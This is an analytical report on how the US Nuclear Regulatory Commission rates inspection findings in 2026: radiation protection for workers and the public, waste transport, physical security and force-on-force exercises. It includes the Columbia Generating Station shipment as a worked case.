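ALARA, "as low as is reasonably achievable", is the principle that a licensee should keep doses well below the limits where it practically can. NRC regulations made it mandatory. In 1991 the agency said it would judge compliance by whether a licensee tracked exposures and reduced them where necessary, not by whether doses were the lowest possible. It admitted that this test was subjective.

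The NRC rated ALARA findings by collective dose, the sum of the doses that all workers on a job receive, measured in person-rem. Poor planning was normally more than minor only if the job's dose exceeded 5 person-rem and was more than 50% above the planned dose. The inspector then checked the plant's average yearly collective dose over three years. The finding was Green if that average was no higher than the industry median when the ROP began, which was 135 person-rem per unit for pressurized water reactors and 240 for boiling water reactors. Above the median, the finding was White if the job's dose exceeded 25 person-rem or if there were more than four smaller occurrences. The NRC chose 25 because it expected senior managers to review any job of that size, and because five jobs of 5 person-rem add up to the same total.

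If poor planning caused a job at a pressurized water reactor to use 32 person-rem instead of the planned 20, the finding was White at a plant averaging 150 person-rem but Green at one averaging 120. The NRC wanted to direct inspectors to the plants with the largest challenges, but it conceded that plant design or a major repair could raise the average regardless of how well the licensee ran its ALARA programme. Licensees also estimated the planned dose themselves, so a high estimate made a finding less likely.

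The 2026 edition has no ALARA branch. President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to reconsider the principle, and the agency proposed deleting it from the regulations. The proposal appeared on 15 July 2026, with comments due by 31 August (National Law Review, 2026). The NRC removed ALARA from the worker ratings on 3 August, before the comment period ended.

The NRC argues that ALARA allows "excessive subjectivity" and inconsistent enforcement. It estimates that the whole proposal would save the industry about $9.5 million a year. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was removing ambiguity and leaving the dose limits alone (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that workers and the public could receive higher doses to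 save the industry money (The Daily Record, 2026, *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*).

The NRC's own position supports Lyman's objection. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), a legal summary, the agency reaffirmed the linear model of radiation risk and rejected a threshold below which a dose counts as safe. If risk rises with any dose above zero, unnecessary doses below the limit cause harm. Yet the worker ratings now treat even a large collective dose of this kind as Green or minor. The proposal would also let some workers exceed certain annual limits under a planned extension, provided they stay within multiyear limits. If the NRC adopts this change, some doses that now count as overexposures may no longer do so.

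### Doses to the public

The NRC's *Public Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* (2026), Appendix D, took effect on 7 August 2026. It has separate branches for releases from the plant, environmental monitoring, control of radioactive material, transport, waste disposal and the protection of large sources. An inspector runs each issue through every branch that applies, and the issue takes the highest colour that results. If an issue is Green as a monitoring failure and White as a release, it is White. This prevents a licensee from getting a lower rating because its lapse also fits a milder category. The NRC does not add ratings together across branches, so two Whites do not make a Yellow, although it may consider the combined effect of several findings about large sources.

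As with findings about workers, the inspector first screens out minor problems. A deficiency is more than minor if it broke a regulatory limit, caused an uncontrolled release of a listed kind, or defeated a barrier in a listed way, such as shipping material in the wrong package. Isolated mistakes in the programme for controlling releases are generally minor.

The effluent branch covers radioactive gases and liquids, leaks, spills and direct radiation from the plant. The material control branch covers items such as contaminated tools that leave the licensee's control. Both branches now use the same dose bands, which the table compares with the material control bands in the NRC's *Public Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* (2021).

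| Dose to a member of the public | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.005 rem (0.05 mSv) | Green | Normally minor |
| 0.005 to 0.025 rem (0.05 to 0.25 mSv) | White | Normally minor |
| 0.025 to 0.1 rem (0.25 to 1 mSv) | White | Green |
| 0.1 to 0.5 rem (1 to 5 mSv) | Yellow | White |
| 0.5 to 1 rem (5 to 10 mSv) | Red | Yellow |
| More than 1 rem (10 mSv) | Red | Red |

In 2021, White began near the ALARA design values for effluents, Yellow at the legal limit, and Red at 0.5 rem, the most that the NRC would authorize for a limited time. The thresholds were low partly because the NRC had an early goal of public confidence, and people care when a licensee loses control of radioactive material, even if the dose is tiny. The Commission later told staff not to base a finding's significance on public confidence alone. White now begins at the legal limit, and Red at 1 rem, twice the dose that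 the NRC would have authorized.

In 2021 the NRC rated effluent releases by the dose calculated with the licensee's standard method. It now generally uses the best estimate of the dose a real person received, and a release can be rated Green even if the calculated dose to a hypothetical neighbour exceeds the limit.

A third change concerns releases that the licensee fails to notice or assess. The 2021 edition rated a substantial failure of the effluent programme White at any dose. This rule came from a large uncontrolled liquid release at a pressurized water reactor. The dose was below 0.001 rem, but the licensee had not assessed the possible effect on the public, and the NRC decided that the site needed a supplemental inspection. Under the 2026 text, the inspector evaluates such a failure for its dose consequences, so a repeat of that event would apparently be rated no higher than Green.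 One listed example is having no data on a release, in which case the inspector must rate the failure by a dose that nobody measured. The NRC notes that a licensee can usually work out an upper bound from tank volumes and samples.

Findings about environmental monitoring, the sampling of air, water and soil around a plant, are always Green because monitoring only checks the controls on releases. If the samples contain unexpected radioactivity, the inspector uses the effluent branch to rate the underlying lapse.

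### Large sources

Plants also hold radioactive sources and waste that would be dangerous if stolen. NRC rules put the largest quantities in Category 1 and the next largest in Category 2. Lapses in protecting this material may never expose anyone to radiation, so the rating depends on how far the licensee lost control of it.

A lapse that contributed to a theft is Yellow for Category 2 material and Red for Category 1. The same colours apply if the licensee sends material to someone without a licence for it and cannot get it back. If the licensee recovers the material, the finding is White. A finding about a storage area outside the plant's protected area is White if the area's barriers or guards failed and the licensee also could not have promptly detected an intruder. Lesser weaknesses in the area are White only if the licensee might also have failed to notice missing material.

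Giving an untrustworthy person unescorted access is a White finding. It drops to Green if a prompt background check then shows that the person was in fact trustworthy, even if the check was done only after an NRC inspector discovered the lapse. The rating therefore depends partly on whether the licensee happened to let in someone trustworthy.

### Packages and waste

Transport findings can still be rated above Green when no harm occurred. The rules depend on two kinds of package. A Type A package is for quantities small enough that an accident should expose a bystander to no more than about 5 rem. For external radiation, this assumes the bystander spends 30 minutes one metre away. Larger quantities normally need a Type B package, which the NRC certifies to withstand severe drops, fire and immersion. Waste with low concentrations of radioactivity can travel in less robust packages if, among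 other conditions, the dose rate three metres from the unshielded material is at most 1 rem per hour.

| Lapse | Green | White | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong package | Less than Type B required | Type B required | More than 5 times the Type A quantity | More than 10 times |
| External radiation above the limit | Up to 2 times, out of public reach | Up to 5 times, if in public reach or above 2 times | 5 to 10 times | More than 10 times |
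| Loose surface contamination above the limit | Up to 5 times | 5 to 50 times | 50 to 100 times | More than 100 times, and public ground contaminated |
| Breach of a package below Type B | No contents lost | Contents lost, public dose up to 0.5 rem, worker dose up to 5 rem | Public dose 0.5 to 1 rem, or worker dose 5 to 25 rem | Higher doses |
| Breach of a Type B package | None | None | No contents lost | Contents lost |
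| Contents outside the package's certificate | No critical limit broken | One broken | More than one broken | None |

The first row applies even if nothing escaped. A Type B package that arrives with its drain valve open can be Yellow, because such packages may hold thousands of times as much radioactivity as a Type A package. The 2026 edition sharply raised the public dose bands for lost contents. A bystander dose of 0.2 rem from a burst Type A package was Red in 2021 and is now White. Some of the external radiation limits have little to do with present-day health risk, because regulators set them partly to keep X-rays from fogging undeveloped photographic film.

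Paperwork failures can be rated as severely as packaging failures. Failing to notify a state governor or Tribal official before a shipment that requires notice crosses the border is White, while a late notice is Green. Emergency instructions with errors that would seriously hamper responders are also White.

The colour of a finding about waste sent to burial sites depends on the waste's class. Class C is the most hazardous class that ordinary near-surface sites accept. Labelling Class C or more hazardous waste as a lower class is a White finding. The same error with Class A or B waste is Green unless it led to improper disposal. In one inspection, the NRC rated a burial-site nonconformance Green because the waste was below Class C and had the physical characteristics that the rules require.

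### Columbia's waste shipment

On 9 November 2016, workers at Columbia Generating Station in Washington state sent a package of contaminated filters to a US Ecology disposal site about 10 miles away. US Ecology found radiation levels more than seven times those on the shipping papers and returned the package, according to Exchange Monitor, a trade publication. Much of the route crossed land closed to the public.

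The NRC sent three inspectors, who proposed a White finding for the shipment and recorded seven Green findings and violations, along with one violation outside the colour system. The operator, Energy Northwest, contested four of the lesser items, and the agency withdrew one, according to the NRC's letter *Columbia Generating Station*. Exchange Monitor's *NRC Issues ‘White’ Safety Finding to Nuclear Power Plant* reported that the White finding became final in July 2017 and brought at least six months of closer oversight.

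Under the 2026 rules, the wrong package alone would make the problem more than minor. The inspector would then measure or calculate the dose rate three metres from the unshielded filters. If it was above 1 rem per hour, the filters needed a Type B package and the finding would be at least White, rising to Yellow above five times that rate and Red above ten times. The sevenfold discrepancy does not determine the colour, because it compares the reading with the shipping papers, not the legal limit. The inspector would also check the radiation-limit branch, where the closed road could count in the licensee's favour, and the branches for waste class and emergency information. Even if all of those branches gave Green, a White rating for packaging would still stand.

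Measurement helped less in deciding when the problem was fixed. The NRC inspected the plant's corrective work in late 2017, and a member of its staff filed a formal dissent. The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) upheld at least one of the objections. The panel could not understand why the NRC had accepted as adequate the licensee's search for the same problem elsewhere.

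## Physical security findings rated by decision tree and by impact and exploitability

A security lapse at a nuclear plant rarely injures anyone, so inspectors have no radiation dose to compare with a limit. They rate most such lapses under the NRC's *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (Part I of Appendix E, effective 9 July 2026), which contains three flowcharts and a matrix. The flowcharts cover missing nuclear material, unsecured information about a plant's defences, and unattended openings such as pipes and tunnels. For everything else, the inspector judges how much the lapse weakened the plant's defences and how easily an attacker could have exploited it, then reads the colour rating from the matrix.

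Analysts have no usable probability for an attack. They also have no realistic failure rate for guards, according to King (2025), *Recommended Revisions to the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process*, the paper in which NRC staff proposed the matrix. Analysts could assume that an attack is certain, much as the NRC assumes an accident when it rates emergency planning, but King calls a probability of 1 inaccurate and overly conservative for security. The assumption does fit security less well than emergency planning, because a weakness can itself attract an attack, whereas a broken siren does not make an accident more likely.

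The ratings depend on where on the site a lapse occurs. The owner-controlled area is the land around the plant, where controls are fairly light. The protected area inside it has a barrier with intrusion detection, and people need background checks to enter without an escort. Vital areas within the protected area hold the equipment that keeps the reactor safe. Attackers would have to disable a complete target set, the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the core or the spent fuel.

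### Missing nuclear material

Special nuclear material means plutonium and certain kinds of uranium, including enriched uranium. Plants hold it mainly as fuel, but detectors and other instruments contain small amounts. A lapse is more than minor if material went missing or turned up in the wrong place.

| What happened | Rating |
|---|---|
| Less than one gram in total, none of it fuel | Green |
| Nothing missing, or found in an approved storage location within 7 days | Green |
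| Found outside an approved location, or found after more than 7 days | White |
| Not found after 7 days, and further searching is unlikely to succeed | Yellow |

Material in an approved location must be easy to find and must not be loose. If searchers find a missing fuel fragment on the floor of the spent fuel pool on the third day, the finding is White, but it is Green if they find the fragment in its proper container on the sixth day.

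The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026) gives the reasons for both numbers. The one-gram limit comes from a rule that licensees need not report transactions of less than a gram. Seven days is enough time to search the records and every approved location, including the spent fuel pool, and the NRC found that longer searches usually went on for months. A long search also suggests that the licensee has several problems with its record-keeping. Neither number measures harm, so losing two grams in an old instrument is rated Yellow, the same as losing a whole fuel assembly.

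The NRC's two documents differ on some details. Under the rules, the seven days start when the licensee discovers that material is missing, but in the technical basis they start when the licensee is ready to search, which could be much later if the search involves the fuel pool. The technical basis also counts material as lost if the licensee found it late or in the wrong place. If inspectors applied that definition, the White cases in the table would become Yellow.

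Some cases have no clear colour. The NRC assigns no colour to material that is still missing after seven days but that the inspector expects the licensee to find, although White seems the natural choice. Loose material that is found before anyone notices it is gone appears to be Green, because it never counted as "missing". A licensee with worse records could therefore get a less severe rating, unless the inspector decides that the material had been missing all along.

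### Unsecured Safeguards Information

Safeguards Information is unclassified but restricted information about how a plant defends itself. A licensee's failure to protect it is more than minor only if the information would be especially useful to an attacker. Examples are the security plan, the list of target sets, the minimum number of armed responders, and detailed facts about at least two characteristics of the design basis threat. Generic guidance also counts if its release could affect several plants. Failures involving other Safeguards Information are minor, although the October 2025 draft of the NRC's *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* rated them Green.

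The inspector then asks how the licensee lost control of the information. If staff put it on a network or emailed it without encryption, the finding is Green as long as someone discovered the mistake within seven days and the licensee began to contain or remove the files within 24 hours after that. Otherwise it is White. If the licensee lost a storage device with approved encryption and a password, the finding is Green if the device was in the protected area or was elsewhere for less than 30 days. It is White if the device was elsewhere for 30 days or more.

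For paper documents and unencrypted devices, the colour depends on the place, the time, and how easily a passer-by would notice them:

| Where the information lay | In plain view, such as on a desk or copier | Out of sight, such as in a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Protected area | Green | Green |
| Owner-controlled or other controlled area, limited access | White after 14 days | White after 30 days |
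| Owner-controlled or other controlled area, without limited access | White after 1 hour | White after 96 hours |
| Elsewhere, limited access | White after 1 hour | White after 96 hours |
| Elsewhere, open to the public | White | White |
| In transit, traceable or with at least one wrapping | Green | Green |
| In transit, neither traceable nor wrapped | White | White |

Access counts as limited if the place was locked or similarly controlled, a known group of people used it, and the licensee recorded who entered. An unmarked storage device always counts as in plain view, because someone might pick it up and plug it into an ordinary computer without knowing what it holds.

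A finding that Safeguards Information was left in the protected area is always Green, because people allowed there unescorted have passed the same background checks as those who may read the information and lack only a need to know it.

The NRC explains the order of the time limits but not their size. Limited access extends the limit for a document in plain view from one hour to 14 days, a factor of 336, but extends the limit for a hidden document by a factor of only 7.5. The limits look like rounded judgements that inspectors can apply consistently. Before the NRC had this decision tree, managers used their discretion, and similar cases got different colours.

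When the NRC rates a finding, it ignores whether anyone unauthorized read the information. It reasons that a licensee can control how it stores a document but not necessarily who comes across it. If two licensees each leave a security plan on an office desk for three hours, in an unlocked building on the owner's land, both get a White finding, even if a stranger photographed only one of the plans. If someone unauthorized did get the information, the NRC deals with that under its Enforcement Policy.

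This approach also spares inspectors from proving that nobody read a document, which they could rarely do. It is the opposite of the NRC's 2026 rule for worker radiation, under which a near miss is Green because nobody exceeded a dose limit. However, exposure can raise the rating only up to a limit. A complete security plan left in a public place is rated White whether it was there for a few minutes or a month.

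### Unattended openings

A drain pipe, tunnel or manhole may let an attacker pass under the fence and its alarms. If the licensee did not protect such an opening adequately and an attacker could have used it, the lapse is more than minor. The inspector finds out where the route starts and ends, then counts the physical barriers and detection systems an attacker would still have to defeat before reaching a complete target set.

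| Opening from outside leads into | Green | White | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected area | Two or more barriers or detection systems left | One left | None left |
| Vital area | One or more left, and only part of a target set within reach | One or more left, with a complete target set within reach | None left, with a complete target set within reach |

Suppose a tunnel starts at a welded manhole cover on the owner's land and passes an alarmed steel door before it reaches a target set inside the protected area. The door and its alarm count as one barrier because they are in the same place. If the licensee's procedures list the manhole cover and security staff check it at regular intervals, there are two barriers and the finding is Green. If nobody checks the cover, the inspector cannot count it and the finding is White. A detection system counts only if the licensee relies on it in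 its protective strategy and an officer on duty is monitoring it.

The NRC counts barriers because an attacker who breaks through one may make noise or become visible, which gives the guards a chance to respond. The count does not include how long each barrier would hold, so a barrier that delays an attacker for a minute counts as much as one that delays them for an hour. But inspectors can count barriers without predicting how an attack would unfold.

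An opening between the protected area and a vital area is always Green, since an attacker must already have passed the outer alarms, and the licensee has programmes to detect insiders. Openings caused by unplanned work are Green if they last less than seven days, because an attacker would find it hard to plan an attack around them. The NRC's technical basis treats any opening shorter than seven days as Green, planned or not, but under the rules a planned five-day opening into the protected area would go to the barrier count and could be Yellow.

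### Impact and exploitability

Inspectors use the matrix for lapses that the flowcharts do not cover, such as a badly trained guard or a missed weapon. They first rate the impact on the plant's physical protection as low, medium or high. A lapse that does not reach "low" is minor. The table gives some of the NRC's examples:

| Subject | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed responders or alarm operators unable to respond | One | Several | A full shift |
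| Unknown weakness in the defences | Attacker could disable part of a target set | Attacker could disable a complete target set, but the guards can respond | Attacker could disable a complete target set, and the guards cannot prevent it |
| Intruders | Could enter undetected, but other measures would probably reveal them | Could enter undetected | One entered, undetected and uncontrolled |
| Searches | Inadequate search, but no contraband present | No example | Contraband entered the protected area |
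| Unescorted access | Granted wrongly | Granted wrongly to an untrustworthy person, who entered | No example |

If several criteria apply, the inspector uses the highest. If none fits, the inspector decides whether the impact was limited, moderate or significant, which brings back some of the judgement that the NRC wanted to remove.

The inspector then rates exploitability, the likelihood that the attacker in the design basis threat could have identified or used the lapse:

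| Factor | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error: whom it affected | Only staff in the most sensitive positions, with no contraband involved | Staff and contractors with unescorted access | Visitors and others without such access, including their vehicles |
| Programme fault: how long it lasted | Less than 30 days | 30 days to one year | More than one year, or unknown |
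| Who could have noticed it | Almost nobody, for example because only Safeguards Information described it | People with access to the site or its ordinary procedures | The public |
| Effect on the detection system around the protected area | Limited or isolated | Several consecutive sections | More than 75% of sections, or a component whose failure alone defeats the system |

A human error is a one-off event that would not have happened if staff had followed adequate procedures. A programme fault is part of the licensee's procedures, training or habits, so an attacker can study it and count on it. The inspector uses only one of the first two rows for each lapse, so at most three factors apply. If more than one does, the inspector averages the levels and rounds to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up. The colour then comes from this matrix:

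| Impact | Exploitability I | Exploitability II | Exploitability III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Green | Green | Green |
| Medium | Green | Green | White |
| High | Green | White | Yellow |

Only three of the nine combinations are rated above Green. A weakness that would let attackers destroy a complete target set, with the guards unable to stop them, is Green if its exploitability is Level I.

### A power fault, an untrained shift and a firearm

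In one of the NRC's examples, a licensee failed to correct a fault in its security power supply. If the plant had lost offsite power, the detection system around the protected area would have failed. The fault affected more than 75% of the system's sections (Level III) and had lasted over a year (Level III). Maintenance records described it, so people with access to the site could have found it (Level II). The average is (3 + 3 + 2) / 3 = 2.67, which rounds to Level III. The impact is medium because intruders could have entered undetected, and the finding is White. If the fault had lasted less than a year, the average would have been 2.33 and the finding Green.

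In another NRC example, officers worked for 60 days without completing their required training, which affected every response position on a shift. The impact is high. The NRC applies only one factor, duration, which puts the lapse at Level II and makes the finding White. By the same reasoning, it would have been Yellow after a year. At 29 days it would have been Green, even with every response position affected, on the theory that an attacker would have had too little time to discover the lapse.

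In the firearm example, a guard searched a contractor's vehicle and missed a gun in a compartment. A licensee escort stayed with the driver and vehicle throughout, but didn't know about the gun. The impact is high because contraband entered the protected area. The error involved an escorted person (Level III), but nobody could readily have observed or predicted it (Level I). These average to Level II, so the finding is White. If only the Level III factor had counted, the finding would have been Yellow.

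The same careless search would have had a low impact and a Green rating if the vehicle had held no gun. The NRC excludes chance from its ratings of unsecured information, but this rating depended on what the contractor happened to be carrying.

The NRC's example of a cyber vulnerability in a security system contains a mistake. The vulnerability lasted between 30 days and one year, which is Level II, but the NRC's explanation of the score reads "existed over one year", which would be Level III. Because the impact is high, Level II gives a White finding and Level III a Yellow one. The printed result is White, which fits the description and the level, so the mistake is probably in the explanation. The October 2025 draft had the same wording, and the NRC did not correct it before the rules took effect.

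### What averaging does to the ratings

Levels I, II and III put lapses in order but do not measure how much more exploitable one is than another, so averaging them is meaningful only if the steps between levels are equal. A hypothetical fault that lasted over a year (III), affected most of the detection system (III) and was almost impossible to notice (I) would average 2.33. That makes it Level II, and with a high impact the finding would be White. If the NRC had numbered the levels 1, 1.5 and 3, the order and the average would be the same, but 2.33 would be closer to Level III and the finding would be Yellow.

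Averaging also means that one Level I factor keeps a finding out of Level III, however bad the other factors are. At most three of the listed factors apply, so the highest possible average that includes a Level I is 2.33. A finding with a Level I factor therefore cannot be rated Yellow, or White if its impact is medium.

This matters most for human errors. The NRC defines human errors as unpredictable and non-repeating, so nearly all of them also meet the Level I test for being hard to notice or predict, as the missed firearm did. An error that affects staff with unescorted access then averages 1.5, which rounds up to Level II, and one that affects a visitor averages 2, so both get the same colour although the NRC gave them different levels.

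Making a lapse worse can lower its rating. Suppose a high-impact programme fault lasted six months (Level II) and was hidden (Level I). The average is 1.5, so the finding is Level II and White. If the fault also disabled one isolated section of the detection system, the inspector would add another Level I. The average would fall to 1.33, which is Level I, and the finding would become Green. An inspector might refuse to apply the rule so literally, since the NRC says the average should identify the "most appropriate" level, but then two inspectors could again reach different colours.

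The NRC argues that averaging is realistic because some factors make a lapse easier to exploit and others make it harder, so the rating should reflect both. Taking the highest level instead, as inspectors do for impact, has its own problems. Every fault older than a year would be Level III even if no attacker could have learned of it, and the missed gun would be Yellow although a licensee escort had watched the driver throughout. According to King, impact is different because a high impact already includes everything that a medium one does.

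The NRC could have let factors offset each other without doing arithmetic on ranks. Its decision tree for Safeguards Information combines ease of discovery and time in a table, with a separate limit for each combination. A similar table for exploitability would let the agency decide directly how much a hidden fault should count after a year.

### The test on 35 past findings

NRC staff tested the matrix on 35 real findings, including every 2024 security finding they had rated with the old tools and some from 2020 to 2023. King reports that 33 kept their colour. The other two were faults in backup power that had each lasted over a year, much like the example above. One plant lost offsite power and had no security power for several hours, and the old tools rated the finding Yellow. At the other, an inspector found the fault before anything happened, and the old tools rated the finding Green.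 The matrix rates both White because it disregards the actual power failure.

The change makes the ratings fairer, because the two licensees had made the same mistake. It also lowers the rating of the one case in which the detection system actually stopped working. The other 33 results are weaker evidence, because they match colours from tools that the staff were replacing because they considered them subjective and inconsistent. The matches show that the new method is about as strict as the old one, but not that either rates security correctly.

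Outsiders cannot easily repeat the test. The Commission decided to withhold details of security findings and the number rated above Green, according to the NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The commissioners did not vote on the matrix. *Staff Requirements Memorandum SECY-25-0087* (Safford, 2026) records that the staff withdrew their request for approval because such changes no longer need Commission approval.

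At a public meeting in June 2025, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had objected that the impact criteria were too subjective and that the NRC overstated how exploitable human errors are, since attackers cannot predict them (Brooks, 2025, *Summary of the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process Public Meeting*). The averaging rule largely addresses the second objection. The institute also wanted milder treatment of contraband, particularly when the person carrying it had no malicious intent, but the final rules still rate any contraband in the protected area as high impact.

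### Several lapses at once

The NRC does not allow inspectors to combine several deficiencies into one of greater significance. If one deficiency has several examples, the worst example determines the colour. Three separate Green lapses remain three Green findings, and Green findings do not move a plant out of column 1 of the Action Matrix.

The industry had asked for a process that would focus on recurring high-risk problems. The staff considered counting repetition in the ratings, but King reports that they rejected the idea because they thought it inappropriate to add up issues of low significance. Combining lapses would also bring back the broad impressions of a licensee's performance that the NRC wanted to remove from its ratings. Inspectors can still look more closely at a recurring problem when they choose what to inspect.

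Separate ratings can understate the danger of lapses that overlap, as they can when ratings are calculated. A camera fault, an absent guard and a badly protected door may each be rated Green, but an attacker could use all three on the same night. The barrier count for openings partly avoids this problem, because an inspector cannot count a barrier or alarm that the licensee has neglected.

The NRC also treats repeated errors as a programme fault if they keep happening because managers tolerate them. Suppose guards had missed contraband repeatedly for over a year and other staff could see how careless the searches were. The duration would be Level III and the visibility Level II. These average 2.5, which rounds up to Level III, and the finding would be Yellow, whereas a single missed firearm is White. The inspector has to show that one underlying fault explains the errors, and cannot just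 add them up.

### Why the matrix stops at Yellow

None of the four tools can rate a finding Red. The highest possible rating is White for unsecured information and Yellow for the other three. A single finding from the matrix can therefore move a plant no further than column 3 of the Action Matrix.

The NRC does not explain in its technical basis why the matrix has no Red. It does say that its performance indicator for security has no Yellow or Red band because there is no risk basis for linking a given level of the indicator to a mandatory plant shutdown. The same argument would support leaving Red out of the matrix, since no calculation connects "high impact" and "Level III" to the chance of core damage. It would also support leaving out Yellow, which the NRC included.

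For rare cases that the security tools cannot rate adequately, inspectors can turn to Appendix M. They must first consult a senior risk analyst and hold a planning meeting of the Significance and Enforcement Review Panel. The NRC expects such cases to include serious failures to carry out a protective strategy that could defeat the design basis threat. Some of these cases could also be rated with the matrix, which gives as an example of high impact a weakness that would let attackers disable a complete target set with the guards unable to prevent it. Such a weakness could be Green, White or Yellow in the matrix, depending on its exploitability, or it could go to the panel for a judgement under Appendix M. The NRC's only criterion for choosing between the two is whether the matrix allows an "adequate" assessment.

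## Mock attacks and cyberattacks

Inspectors who rate a security lapse with the matrix must predict whether the guards could still stop an attack. The NRC can also test this with a force-on-force exercise, in which mock attackers try to reach and destroy a target set while the plant's guards try to stop them. The NRC has run these exercises since 1991. In 2005 Congress required it to hold them at least every three years, to simulate the design basis threat as fully as practicable, and to limit conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

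### How an exercise runs

According to the NRC, inspectors spend two weeks at the plant, separated by a two-week gap. In the first week they tour the site, study the licensee's defensive strategy, discuss possible attacks in tabletop drills, and write the scenario. The mock attackers turn the scenario into a detailed mission plan, which they rehearse during the gap. In that time the licensee may object to anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. The attack takes place in the second week, with blank-firing weapons and laser equipment that simulates gunfire. The licensee then critiques its own performance, and the inspectors check that it has recorded every fault for correction.

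Before September 2001, plants supplied their own attackers, often guards from the same site or members of police tactical teams. The NRC says this made the tests inconsistent. It now uses attackers trained to its own standards, provides the laser equipment and writes the scenarios. The attackers are still not fully independent, because the industry manages both attack teams. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) runs one, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra run the other. NRC inspectors and advisers from US Special Operations Command supervise them.

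### The rule that makes a lost exercise Green

The NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), Part II of Appendix E, took effect on 1 January 2026. The NRC had restricted earlier editions to official use. The new edition has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | Rating | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target set | Any deficiencies go to the ordinary security tools | None specific to the exercise |
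| Indeterminate | An anomaly skewed the result, or nobody could reliably tell who won | Any deficiencies go to the ordinary security tools | A review of corrective measures, an NRC visit to one of the licensee's own exercises, or a new NRC exercise |
| Ineffective | The attackers destroyed or compromised every component of the target set | Green | A review of corrective measures and a new NRC exercise |

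The attackers fail if even one component of the target set survives. The result can be indeterminate even when the guards win, if they used methods that were not part of the site's strategy or training. After an indeterminate result, the NRC must run a new exercise if it gathered no usable information. If it gathered some, it can attend one of the licensee's own exercises when there were several problems with the guards' response, or just review the corrective measures when the problems were isolated.

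A lost exercise can get a less serious rating than a deficiency in an exercise that the guards won. The loss is always Green, but the deficiency can be White or Yellow under the matrix.

Suppose a guard post has failed to cover one route to a target set for two years, and the guards have no other way to stop an attack along it. If an inspector notices this on a tour, the finding is Yellow. The impact is high, and the duration (Level III) and visibility to people with site access (Level II) average 2.5, which rounds up to Level III. But if mock attackers use the same route and destroy the target set, the finding is Green. The NRC lets its security managers look further at flaws in a licensee's strategy that the exercise procedure does not capture, but it sets no criteria for when they should.

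### Arguments over the Green rating

In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff defended the lenient treatment of lost exercises and asked the commissioners to go further by no longer treating a loss as a performance deficiency. The staff argued that exercises include simulations and time-outs that can distort the result, and that the labels "effective" and "ineffective" had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. A licensee that expects a penalty for losing has a reason to argue for an easier attack.

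In a September 2025 letter, NEI and its members supported taking the exercises out of the rating process. They wanted oversight to emphasize improvements to plants' defences "rather than 'pass/fail' outcomes". Jeremy Groom, acting director of the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, made a similar case in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), where he said he expects both sides to think more about what they can learn if the exercises aren't scored. Neither he nor the staff gave any measurements of how much the labels had hindered learning.

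The 2025 rule also separates the rating from the response. The NRC normally leaves the licensee to correct a Green finding, but after a lost exercise it tests the plant again whether the rating is Green or White. A White rating would add a supplemental inspection.

The argument against a Green rating is that the mock attackers had only the capabilities that every plant must be able to withstand, and in a real attack they would probably have caused core or fuel damage. The NRC acknowledges that exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors could not readily see in a licensee's written plans. Its inspectors still record ineffective exercises at plants that have already been through several. The staff's proposal listed a possible loss of accountability as a drawback, since licensees would no longer receive violations for the outcome.

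The artificiality of mock attacks is a stronger argument against rating the result than against rating its cause. Guards may lose because of a time-out or because their strategy left a route uncovered, and only the second is a lapse by the licensee. The NRC already makes this distinction for broken equipment. It could leave a lost exercise without a colour and use the matrix to rate whatever caused the loss. Instead, the 2025 rule gives every lost exercise the same colour.

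The staff's proposal could have moved the NRC in this direction, because inspectors would still assess "other deficiencies" as appropriate. But the staff wrote that licensees would address performance weaknesses in exercises through their own corrective programmes, without receiving violations. They modelled this on emergency preparedness, where a licensee that misses its own weakness can get a White finding, but they proposed no matching rule for security exercises.

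### From NRC-led to licensee-led exercises

The commissioners approved most of the proposal in April 2026. According to a memorandum by Safford, the Commission's secretary, the NRC will describe exercise results in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses. Licensees may take a larger part in writing the scenarios. The NRC will still choose the target sets, the routes of attack and the attackers' capabilities, and must approve the scenarios.

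The commissioners rejected one staff request, for two exercises in each three-yearly inspection. The staff wanted two because a single exercise may end quickly or test only one line of attack. The commissioners kept one exercise, along with an NRC inspection of another that the licensee runs itself.

The larger change comes after the current three-year cycle, which began on 1 January 2026. The NRC will then stop running exercises and instead observe a single exercise run by the licensee. Staff must give the commissioners a transition plan by June 2028. Only NRC-led exercises use independent attackers, standardized laser equipment and scenarios written by the NRC. Unless the plan replaces these, the NRC will lose its three main protections against conflicts of interest, which the law still requires it to limit. The commissioners told staff to look for unintended consequences of giving up the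 NRC's equipment and attackers.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) opposes the change. Its *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) stresses that Congress mandated the inspections after the September 11 attacks to test security forces independently. Its *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* blames a decade of changes made under industry pressure, followed by directives from the Trump administration. Groom responds that the NRC would "never" hand over all control and that licensees' knowledge of their own plants will make the attacks more realistic. Licensees know their weak points better than inspectors, but they have the most to lose if an attack exploits one. The NRC's own account of the years before 2001 gives UCS's concern some support.

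Staff also planned two changes that did not need the commissioners' approval. A scoring system that the industry is developing would cap how many of the design basis threat's capabilities an exercise can include. The NRC would also stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through unattended openings. Inspectors would then rely more on other inspections and on the barrier count.

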